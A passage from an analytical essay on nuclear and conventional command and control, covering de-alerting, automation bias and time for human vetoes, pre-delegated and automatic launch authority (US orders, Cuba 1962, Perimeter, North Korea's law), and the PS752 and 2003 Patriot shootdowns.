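The calculation assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If the attacker's failures all had one cause, such as a mistake about how strong the silos are, either all ten missiles would survive or none would, and the chance of retaliation would be only 5%. Even a 40% risk of retaliation may not deter a government that fears being attacked. If being struck first would be as bad for it as losing the ten cities, striking becomes the better choice once it thinks an attack on itself is more than 40% likely.

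Their estimates for real forces are more persuasive. If both countries had taken every missile off alert in 2012 and one had then launched a surprise attack, about 37 Russian or 88 American warheads would probably have survived in silos. They calculate that 37 warheads exploding over American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. No plausible gain would justify that risk, although a government convinced that war was coming anyway might still take it.

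Some historical evidence favors the supporters. In 1989 General Colin Powell, then the most senior American officer, warned that putting nuclear weapons back on ships during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later, after President Bush decided to remove the weapons, Powell ordered them off the ships. NATO lengthened the time it would need to prepare its nuclear aircraft from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. These changes did not lead to a race, but they were never tested in a crisis between nuclear powers in which both sides wanted the weapons back.

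Opponents of de-alerting also want to keep the option of launching on warning. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* explains that many of them dislike launch on warning as a policy but think the option helps deter an attack. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress in 2012 that missiles ready for prompt launch give a president the most time to consider. Cartwright's group argued that such missiles severely restrict a president's deliberation. Payne is right that a president can wait longer to order the launch of a weapon that fires at once, but only if the weapon will survive the wait, and a missile in a silo may not.

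The safest course is therefore to slow the firing of weapons that can survive an attack. In 1998 Britain kept one submarine hidden at sea but lengthened its notice to fire from minutes to days. The government refused to keep the submarines in port or store their warheads ashore, because deploying either in a crisis could cause escalation. The United States could take many of its silo missiles off alert while its submarines stayed at sea. A country without survivable forces would take a much larger risk by slowing its weapons.

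### A veto with seconds to use it

A veto is of little use if the person holding it has no time to think. Under pressure, people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites research in which this bias grew stronger as people had less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the operator of an American Patriot air-defence system had less than ten seconds before it shot down an allied Tornado aircraft.

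The army then kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a later incident, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare and not realising that this was the last human step before firing. The system then automatically attacked a friendly aircraft.

Loud alarms can make people more deferential to automated systems. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a report of incoming missiles was false, although he said the system had given the attack its "highest" confidence. Horowitz and colleagues describe a siren and a red screen flashing "launch", and warn that such alerts can worsen automation bias. Petrov resisted them, but a government cannot infer from his case alone how often other officers would.

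A weak veto can also do harm. Suppose an operator catches only 5% of a machine's mistakes. If engineers rely on him and let the machine make twice as many, there will be 90% more mistaken attacks than with the original machine and no operator.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress. The group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains that the figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a basic picture of the road, and their understanding improves until about seven. But while a driver can look at the road, a weapons operator may have to question a target that a program has assembled from satellite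 images and intercepted signals. The group also reports that human control of the Patriot missile system was already no longer meaningful at just under ten seconds, which is evidence against the five-second figure. It concedes that five seconds makes judgement possible but does not guarantee it.

The delay is a disadvantage in battle, because an operator who spends five seconds on each target would need five minutes to review 60, and an enemy without the rule could fire throughout. The group would exempt defences against incoming munitions. Some of these defences must destroy a rocket within milliseconds. The exemption is sensible, because the shot is aimed at a projectile and waiting would make it useless.

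A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) questions whether the last second is the right time for human judgement. A commander can decide beforehand where a weapon may operate, what it may attack and when it must abort, while the person asked to click "approve" may have been awake for 18 hours. This is a strong case for careful limits, but the commander sets them before knowing how an enemy will try to deceive the weapon. A person checking later can catch the deception if they have time and some evidence that did not come from the weapon itself.

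American law has not settled how much human control is required. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, and in June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite it. In July three House members introduced a bill that would leave the final decision on lethal force to people, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The House passed its annual defence bill that month, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the Senate's version had stalled.

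*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists what the Senate committee wants autonomous weapons to have, including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and enough data for the people in control. The list sets no minimum time for intervening, so a stop button would satisfy it even if the operator had only half a second to press it.

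## Nuclear weapons: delegated and automatic launch authority

Governments that have delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons have mostly given it to people rather than machines, and usually in secret. The American case is the best documented because researchers spent years getting the orders declassified.

Presidents first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence, where a commander who waited for permission might let a bomber through. Burr dates the first instructions to the mid-1950s. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, summarises a draft from February 1957. The draft limited commanders to the necessary number and size of weapons and the necessary military targets, and required them to report any use to the president immediately. The National Security Archive describes the resulting authority to fire at incoming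 bombers as almost automatic, but finds that presidents tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances.

Eisenhower then approved instructions in late 1959 that gave top commanders authority to retaliate, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The defence secretary also received this authority (National Security Archive, 2001). The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that planners thought the most likely case would be a first strike after which "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and the Defense Department.

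Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific command's procedures as a RAND analyst, later wrote that communications between Hawaii and Washington failed for part of most days. He also wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in Hawaii, had passed his authority down to officers who often lost contact with Hawaii themselves. If Ellsberg was right, loss of contact, one of the Joint Chiefs' two conditions for a launch, was regularly met in peacetime, and the only other condition was a confirmed nuclear attack. Eisenhower had wanted only six or seven officers to read the instructions, but more than that held the authority.

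Kennedy and Johnson appear to have kept the arrangement. The National Security Archive (2018) reports that in March 1964 Johnson approved a set of instructions, codenamed "Furtherance", for a surprise Soviet attack. By 1968 his advisers thought the plan was dangerously rigid. According to notes of a White House meeting on 14 October, published by the Archive, it applied if the president "has been killed or cannot be found". Commanders would then have launched a nearly automatic full strike on the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack had been small or accidental. The plan also included a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

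President Johnson's advisers proposed letting commanders make a limited response against the country responsible for an attack, and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive. Johnson ordered the change, Burr (2012) reports.

Later presidents took back at least some of the authority, but the public record is too thin to establish whether they took back all of it. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of pre-delegation still existed, and a White House official refused to comment.

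### What secret instructions could deter

Since the orders were secret, they could have deterred a decapitation strike only if Soviet leaders guessed that they existed. This was fairly easy to guess, because nobody doubted that surviving American officers would want to retaliate after an attack on Washington, and a Soviet planner could assume that a government with thousands of weapons had arranged for them to do so. Katz's reasoning about secret contracts implies that the planner would have learned more from the officers' evident motives than from a copy of the orders.

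But the planner could hardly have guessed the details. A Soviet leader who did not know that his attack would also lead to China's destruction had no extra reason for restraint, and China's leaders could not avoid punishment for someone else's decision. Including China in the plan therefore deterred no one and greatly increased the harm a mistake would cause.

Deterrence may not have been the main purpose. The notes from 1968 describe Furtherance as a way to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command. The National Security Archive thinks presidents issued such instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange. This makes sense if isolated commanders would otherwise have improvised after an attack.

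### Cuba, October 1962

The Soviet Union sent close to a hundred short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba in 1962, along with the longer-range missiles that caused the crisis. The short-range weapons were meant to destroy an invasion force, but they could not deter an invasion because American leaders did not know the warheads were there.

Soviet documents and testimony that came out in the 1990s suggest that Moscow tightened its control as the danger grew. In the summer of 1962, Khrushchev apparently told General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, that he could use short-range nuclear weapons against a landing if he could not reach Moscow. The general staff drafted a written version in September, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, did not sign it. On 22 October, Moscow told Pliyev to prepare to fight without nuclear weapons. On 27 October, it categorically forbade him to use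 them without its permission.

Pliyev's troops still had the warheads, and historians have found no evidence of locks that would have enforced the ban. If the United States had invaded, the outcome would have depended on whether officers facing defeat obeyed an order from Moscow.

Pliyev's deputies acted on their own on 27 October. Soviet air-defence crews had orders not to fire at American aircraft without higher approval. That morning an American U-2 flew over Cuba, photographing Soviet positions. Generals Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz could not reach Pliyev and ordered a crew to shoot the plane down before it left. The missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Malinovsky responded with a mild reprimand for acting hastily.

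On 23 October, Kennedy and his advisers had planned to bomb an anti-aircraft site if the Soviets shot down a U-2, and Kennedy had delegated authority to the defence secretary to order the raid if the president could not be reached. When a U-2 was shot down on the 27th, Kennedy was available and held the raid back. An official who simply applied the plan would have retaliated against the Soviet Union for a shootdown that Moscow had not ordered.

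On the same day, American destroyers found a Soviet submarine, B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice charges to signal that it should surface. Washington had told Moscow what these signals meant, but the explanation seems not to have reached the crew. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, a senior officer named Vasili Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky.

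Other officers remembered the day differently. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya compares their accounts in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). The captain of another submarine doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby.

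The officers also disagreed about what they were allowed to do. Some recalled a firm rule that only Moscow could authorize firing the torpedo. Others recalled an admiral telling them before they sailed that they could use it if an attack holed the hull. It is therefore unclear how close B-59 came to firing and whether firing would have broken its orders. Unclear orders were dangerous in themselves, because a captain who is unsure of his authority has to work it out during a crisis, when he is least able to think clearly.

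### Perimeter, step by step

Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after a decapitation strike, went into service in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system and was an important source for David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). The table separates their testimony from what tests have confirmed.

| Step | Evidence |
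|---|---|
| Leaders or the general staff switch the system on in a crisis | Testimony; Lewis and Tertrais also report it |
| Sensors look for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on home soil | Testimony; the design is secret |
| The system checks whether its links to the high command still work | Testimony |
| If there have been explosions and the links are dead, a few officers in a deep bunker gain authority to launch | Testimony; accounts differ on how free they are to refuse |
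| A command missile takes off and broadcasts launch orders as it flies | Flight tests |
| Other missiles launch when they receive the order | A test in November 1984 |

*The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, an Asia-Pacific Leadership Network commentary, describes Perimeter as launching its command missile automatically if an American strike disables Russia's command system. That contradicts the testimony about the officers in the bunker. The people who worked on the system were better placed to know, although none of them can say how Russia has changed it since. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

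Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A Soviet leader with a doubtful warning and only minutes to decide could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. In the waiting formula, this reduces the loss from waiting to check an alarm. Perimeter could have this effect while it was still secret, because only Soviet leaders had to know about it, but it could deter an American attack on those leaders only if the United States knew about it too.

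The conditions in the table are stricter than a radar warning, but meeting them would not prove that the United States had attacked. A terrorist bomb or an accident with a Soviet warhead, combined with a communications failure, might satisfy them. The officers in the bunker would then have to judge what had happened, with almost no way of finding out.

### The false warning of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow. His job was to tell his superiors whether an alarm was real, and he had no authority to launch anything. The system reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false before he could be sure. Ground radar later showed nothing, and investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

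He reasoned, in part, that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. Some invented figures show how much the number of missiles can matter. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is one in 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is one in 1,000, and the satellites never miss an attack. An alarm then has about a 9% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few, an alarm showing so few has only about a 0.2% chance of being real.

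Designers could give a machine Petrov's rule if they thought of it beforehand. But the rule depends on a belief about the enemy's plans, and an enemy who learned of it could begin with five missiles aimed at the leadership. Petrov's argument was good partly because nobody knew he would use it.

Petrov may not have prevented a war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone, without confirmation from radar. That does not make Petrov's judgement less sound, but it means the system had other safeguards that night, which an automatic system that acted on the satellite data would have lacked.

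### The proposal for an American automatic system

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States should consider automating its response to a nuclear attack. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order. They proposed an artificial intelligence system that would do all three, using responses chosen in advance. They preferred this to relying on stronger forces that could survive an attack, or on better warning and pre-emption.

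Part of their argument is sound. A president with six minutes to decide has less control than the formal rules suggest, and choosing responses in advance allows more thought than choosing them during an attack. It would also be poor planning to wait for new weapons to expose the problem.

Lack of time is mainly a problem for weapons that cannot survive an attack. American submarines at sea can wait to launch, provided someone with authority is alive and can reach them. The risk of losing contact may justify better radios, a successor who would survive the attack or, at most, delegating launch authority to an officer, but it does not require a system that launches automatically on warning of an attack.

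A system fast enough to meet Lowther and McGiffin's deadline would have to act before anyone could check the warning. In the break-even test for retaliation, such a system raises the rate of needless use, f, but reduces the rate of attacks only slightly, because an attacker already expects the submarines to respond. In the later British surveys, automating a nuclear threat had modest and inconsistent effects, which is little evidence that automation would deter enough attacks to offset the added needless use.

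Luke O'Brien replied in the same online journal that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for artificial intelligence, said he favoured using AI widely in the armed forces but would pause at nuclear command and control. The government did not adopt the proposal.

### Command that loosens as a crisis deepens

A leader who switches on Perimeter changes the command system during a crisis. Narang thinks such changes matter more than a system's peacetime label. A regional power may keep warheads separate from missiles for years, then assemble them and hand them to field units once it fears an invasion. Pakistan is the usual example, because it plans to use nuclear weapons early against a stronger Indian army.

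The same country may therefore switch from failing safe to failing deadly within days. An enemy who sees the change coming has a reason to attack before it happens, and one who misses it may attack afterward, believing that the weapons are still locked away.

Arceneaux argues that giving officers the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis can lead to nuclear war even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines. The change looks like preparation to attack, and it gives officers more influence just when leaders may want to back down. It also happens when information is at its worst.

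His most worrying case is Russia. Its rules require the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff to act together, and he writes that it stores warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. If Ukraine or NATO seemed close to threatening Russian territory or President Putin's rule, Moscow might start moving warheads from its twelve central stores to its bases before either had done so. Western governments could see the movement and consider striking first, or helping Ukraine to do so, and Russian officers would then have reason to use the weapons before they lost them.

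This describes Russia's shorter-range weapons better than its long-range ones. The warheads that Kristensen and McKinzie counted as ready for launch within minutes must already be on their missiles, so for that part of the force the dangerous period is under way before any crisis starts.

Arceneaux considers China safer. Its missile force answers directly to the Central Military Commission, a political commissar oversees the stored warheads, and units receive them only on orders from the top. He expects China to release warheads to units only after long conventional fighting. But his essay dates from 2023, and the Pentagon has since reported that China is working towards launching on warning, which is hard to combine with keeping warheads in storage.

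The Cuban case shows that early loosening is not inevitable, since Moscow took authority back from Pliyev as the crisis grew. Arceneaux also has no example of a nuclear war that began the way he describes, so his argument rests on reasoning about incentives. It is still a good reason for caution in a crisis, because waiting for a clear example would mean waiting for a nuclear war.

Outsiders can do little to change another state's command system directly. Pakistan refused an American offer of permissive action links because it feared the locks would contain a way to disable its weapons. Britain also declined them, preferring to trust its officers. Arceneaux therefore suggests that other states reduce the threats that make a government want to delegate, first by no longer talking about overthrowing it. Pulling forces back from its borders would reassure it more but might also tempt it to attack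 a neighbour. He would like an eventual treaty limiting short-range nuclear weapons, which put the most pressure on leaders to delegate, but he thinks one is unlikely.

### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea is Arceneaux's third case. Public reports have confused delegation with automatic launch more often in this case than in the others. The two ideas come from separate texts.

| | Nuclear law of September 2022, Article 3 | Constitution as revised in March 2026, Article 89 |
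|---|---|---|
| Who commands the nuclear forces | Kim Jong Un, as head of state affairs | Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission |
| Role of the nuclear command organisation | It assists Kim from decision to execution | Kim may delegate the use of nuclear forces to it |
| Automatic strike | Yes, if an attack puts the command system in danger | None in the published accounts |

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law replaced one from 2013. Davenport (2022) reported in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the new law was the first to include the words "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". The strike would follow a plan decided in advance. The law also allows a nuclear strike when North Korea judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "on the horizon".

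The trigger for the automatic strike is very broad. Eisenhower's commanders needed both a confirmed nuclear attack and a loss of communication. North Korea's law requires only that hostile forces attack and put the command system "in danger", so someone trying to provoke a launch would have much less to fake. The attack could be conventional, and Kim could be alive and still able to communicate. A cyber attack on the command network might also qualify.

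"Automatically" need not mean that a machine decides. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) comes from a website that specialises in North Korea. It sets out five ways in which Kim could arrange for a launch when he cannot order one:

- He could prepare an order in advance, for commanders to carry out if he is killed or cut off.
- He could name a line of successors.
- He could order a strike himself but leave the details to officers.
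- He could give officers authority to decide if they lose contact with him.
- He could combine these, for example by delegating only short-range weapons.

According to the analysis, the law most closely resembles a prepared order. Like a British letter of last resort, such an order settles the decision beforehand, but Kim has announced what it contains. It also suits him politically, because a named successor might become a rival, and he has replaced his senior officers so often that he seems unlikely to trust them with the choice. However, the arrangement depends entirely on getting one message out in time, which gives an enemy more reason to target Kim.

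In the APLN commentary, the South Korean researcher Lee Sangkyu also considers it excessive to read delegation into the clause, but expects North Korea to try to build something like Perimeter in the long term. 38 North's *Quick Take*, written after the constitution came out in 2026, argues instead that the 2022 law had already delegated launch authority and that Article 89 merely made existing plans public.

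The earlier reading fits the wording better, since the automatic clause does not name anyone who receives authority. But the dispute is partly about terms, because unless North Korea has built sensors and software that nobody has reported, some officer has to judge that the command system is in danger and send the prepared order. That gives him considerable power, whatever the law calls it.

The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates Article 89 of the country's constitution as saying that Kim "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The institute's commentary says that he "should" delegate, but its translation makes delegation optional. Article 89 does not show that he has delegated this authority.

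After South Korea's unification ministry released North Korea's revised constitution in May 2026, many news reports conflated it with the North's 2022 nuclear law. Fox News presented the words "automatically and immediately" as an updated provision. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) reported that the constitution now required an automatic launch, but cited Article 3 of the nuclear law as the source. It also linked the change to the attacks on Iran's leaders, which cannot explain wording North Korea published in 2022.

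North Korea posted the constitution on its website Naenara in November 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* confirms that the posted text gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and the power to delegate their use to the command organisation, but does not mention an automatic launch. The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) also found the text largely identical to the May version. The two newspapers disagree about whether the small differences are additions or omissions, but the differences they describe concern the cabinet and lay judges, not nuclear weapons.

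The difference between the texts matters most if Kim dies suddenly. Article 89 would allow a launch only if he had already delegated the authority to order one. Otherwise, only the prepared plan under the 2022 law would remain. Kwon, writing in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, quotes Professor Park Won-gon as saying that the new framework could let a nuclear response go ahead even if Kim could not decide. That is right if Kim signs an order beforehand, but Article 89 does not itself delegate the authority.

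Delegation to a central organisation may also fail to ensure retaliation, because its members could be killed alongside Kim. North Korea has been spreading its weapons among mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy but easier to cut off from headquarters. The Institute for the Study of War therefore considers the power to delegate probably necessary but not sufficient for retaliation. Reliable retaliation would require delegating authority further down, to the officers Kim trusts least.

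Publishing the texts makes sense as a way for North Korea to commit itself to retaliation. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, and it can see from the law that killing Kim may not prevent a nuclear response. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, cites estimates of 60 to 100 weapons, so even a badly organised retaliation could be terrible, and that prospect could deter South Korea even if it doubted that the system was reliable.

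The same publicity may encourage an earlier and larger attack if war seems certain, because an attacker would want to destroy the launchers and radio links along with Kim. 38 North warned in its earlier analysis that Kim may feel pressure to use his weapons before he loses them if he doubts that the prepared order would get through. When the law appeared, Ellen Kim's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* also warned of instability in a crisis. North Korea's weak early warning increases the risk, because an officer who cannot see an attack clearly has to judge from rumours, silence and nearby explosions whether the command system is in danger.

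### Pledges of human control

Nuclear-armed governments have begun to promise that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision, the first time the United States and China had publicly agreed on this. Their statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a way to verify it.

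The pledge also allows nearly all delegation. An American commander under Eisenhower's instructions was a human in control of a nuclear decision, and so are the officers in Perimeter's bunker, if the testimony about them is right. Even North Korea could claim to meet the standard if an officer sends Kim's prepared order. The pledge rightly rules out machines that launch without a human decision, but it still allows arrangements in which a person must act within minutes on information from a machine.

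A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred the government from spending money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In December 2024, Congress instead included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A statement of policy is weaker than a ban on spending, and this one concerns how people carry out the president's decision more than how he reaches it.

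The United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 on the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and to publish policies that confirm this. A large majority voted in favour. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against, although the American government had already made a similar promise. Such resolutions do not bind governments, and no treaty in force in 2026 requires a person to make the decision to launch.

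## Local commanders and air defences in conventional crises

An air-defence crew may have less than a minute to decide whether a mark on its radar is a missile or a friendly aircraft, and nobody can undo a hit. Crews have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles often enough for governments to hold inquiries, so there is better evidence about these decisions than about nuclear launches.

### Flight PS752

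At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American forces were using, in retaliation for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), the force that protects Iran's ruling system, expected a counter-attack. It moved mobile missile units around Tehran and put them on their highest alert, but the capital's international airport stayed open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from there at 06.12. Less than three minutes later a Guards crew fired at it, and all 176 people on board died.

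The most detailed account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). Canada lost 55 citizens, and its team had no access to the crash site or the witnesses, but could check Iran's statements against classified intelligence. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) reproduces long passages from the final report by Iran's own investigators, who left the armed forces to investigate their own conduct.

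According to the Iranian investigators, the crew had not realigned its system with north after moving, so its bearings were off by 105 degrees. An airliner to the southeast, climbing away from the airport, therefore appeared to be approaching from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The Canadian team thinks this explanation is likely.

The operator classed the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56. Iran's investigators say he tried to report it to a coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message never arrived. He fired 20 seconds after that, and again half a minute later. The Guards' aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but by this timeline he took 43.

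Iran's investigators concluded that the operator needed the centre's approval to fire, and AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports the same finding from an earlier stage of their inquiry. This finding suits his superiors, but the Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted it. The team thinks commanders had probably passed authority to fire further down than usual because of the alert, though very probably not as far as the operator. The shot was therefore probably unauthorised. The operator fired when he could not reach his superiors, as did the Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba in 1962.

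Waiting for an answer would have been worthwhile. Janes (2020) reports that the centre might have recognised the alignment error, because it had cleared the flight for departure. The operator also needed to be highly certain before firing, given the possible harm. Suppose a cruise missile would have killed 44 people and shooting it down would have hurt nobody. With 176 lives at risk if the target was an airliner, he should have fired only if he was more than 176/(176 + 44), or 80%, sure that it was a missile.

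The alert made him more likely to think so. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned every unit to be vigilant. Iran says the unit moved at 04.54 and stayed on standby until five minutes before Flight PS752 took off. The Canadian team thinks it was probably operating as soon as it had moved. Four other airliners left the airport in that interval and passed the crew on similar paths, and each would have appeared to come from the same wrong direction. Either the crew or its commanders could have noticed the pattern.

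Iran's armed forces had judged the risk of mistaking a departing airliner for an enemy to be low. They cleared four air routes near the Iraqi border and required military approval before any airliner started its engines. Flight PS752 had that approval, but nobody has shown that the missile crew that shot it down was told. The armed forces' risk assessment is not much use as a safeguard, because they repeated it after the 176 deaths, allowing for the errors that had occurred, and again found that the flight had been safe to depart.

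Announcing the alert would have made this delegation safer, because airlines could have kept their aircraft away and given the air-defence crew fewer chances to make a mistake. British Airways learned of the missile attack at 03.25 and started keeping its flights out of Iranian airspace. At 03.40 American regulators banned American airlines from the area, but they did not send their notices to Ukraine. Iran issued no warning for Tehran before Flight PS752 took off.

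### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The American crews who fired Patriot missiles at friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq had more authority than the Iranian operator. Their main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed three incidents. In two, Patriot crews shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. In the third, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy one. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* explains that the battery had mistakenly tracked his aircraft, so the pilot was reacting to a known power to shoot, though he and the battery were on the same side.

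The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Programmers had based the Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend. The aircraft also failed to answer the radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

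The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. They followed their rules for self-defence when they shot down the Tornado jet. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators reached the same conclusion.

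The inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation gives ten seconds for the same incident. If they had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Extra time is of limited use to people who have no reason to doubt the system and no other source to check.

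The Board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Crews also mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft, which is a low error rate per sortie but 18% of the eleven targets. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of the targets. Whether the same software is acceptable or dangerous can therefore depend on how many missiles the enemy fires.

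The Board wanted operators to have more control and aircraft to have safe corridors for their return. It also wanted the army to repair the identification system, whose faults had shown up in many exercises. More control would have done little to protect the Tornado without better information, since a human crew already made the decision to fire.

### Trigger, delegation or alert

| | Flight PS752 | The Tornado |
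|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Misaligned bearings made a departing airliner look like an incoming missile | Broad criteria matched a descending aircraft whose identification system had failed |
| Delegation | The operator probably had no authority to fire alone | The crew had authority to fire in self-defence and followed its rules |
| Conditions around the crew | Highest alert beside an open airport | An isolated battery under a busy flight path |

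Delegation contributed most clearly to the Tornado's loss, because the rules allowed a crew with a poor view of the airspace to fire on overly broad criteria. Removing that authority would have endangered batteries under real attack, which could not have waited for a relayed answer. Narrowing the criteria would have added much less risk if Iraq had few of the missiles that the existing criteria covered.

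The air defence unit in Tehran fired despite a rule against firing without approval. A physical lock might have enforced the rule, but it would also have disabled the unit in a real attack if communications were down. Closing the airport for the night would have protected the airliners regardless of what the unit's crew believed or who had authority to fire. The decision to keep it open therefore deserves more of the blame than Iran's investigators gave it.

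Neither error involved an enemy trying to deceive the crew. The Canadian team found no evidence that jamming had cut off the Iranian operator, and thought an overloaded network could explain the lost contact. Both errors occurred in a nearly fixed environment, and better alignment checks, codes and flight routes could have prevented them. Iran's wider system of delegation, however, faces opponents who plan their attacks around it.

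### Iran's mosaic defence

General Mohammad Jafari of the Guards studied the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and in 2005 he drew up a plan for fighting on after an enemy had destroyed the central command. Iranians call it mosaic defence. El País' *‘Defensa mosaico’, la estrategia con la que Irán resiste la embestida* draws on the work of Michael Connell, a former American intelligence officer who described the system in 2010. The system has 31 commands, one for the city of Tehran and one for each of 30 provinces, and their commanders have more freedom than usual to respond to threats. Hilotin (2026), in *Iran’s chain-of-command in chaos*, dates the division into commands to 2008, three years after the plan.

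Iran could not expect to win a conventional war against the United States, so it aimed to make the war long and expensive enough for its enemy to give up. *Iran's war doctrine revealed* (Hilotin) explains that provincial commanders can continue fighting on their own if they lose contact with Tehran.

Mosaic defence combines delegation with dispersal, which spreads weapons and headquarters around the country so that no single attack can destroy them all. A government could adopt either without the other.

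Iran may also have named successors in advance. Pogled.info, a Bulgarian website, claims that every important post had four replacements, whose identities were secret, but its article is a compilation that offers little support, so the number is doubtful. In *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Sharifi describes six military appointments in 48 hours in August 2026 to close gaps left by the war. Such long gaps suggest that any list of successors was incomplete, or that the war had killed many of the people on it.

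### From the strikes of 28 February to the ceasefire

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, along with senior commanders. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Iran struck back at Israel, American bases and Gulf states, where it also hit energy plants and other non-military targets.

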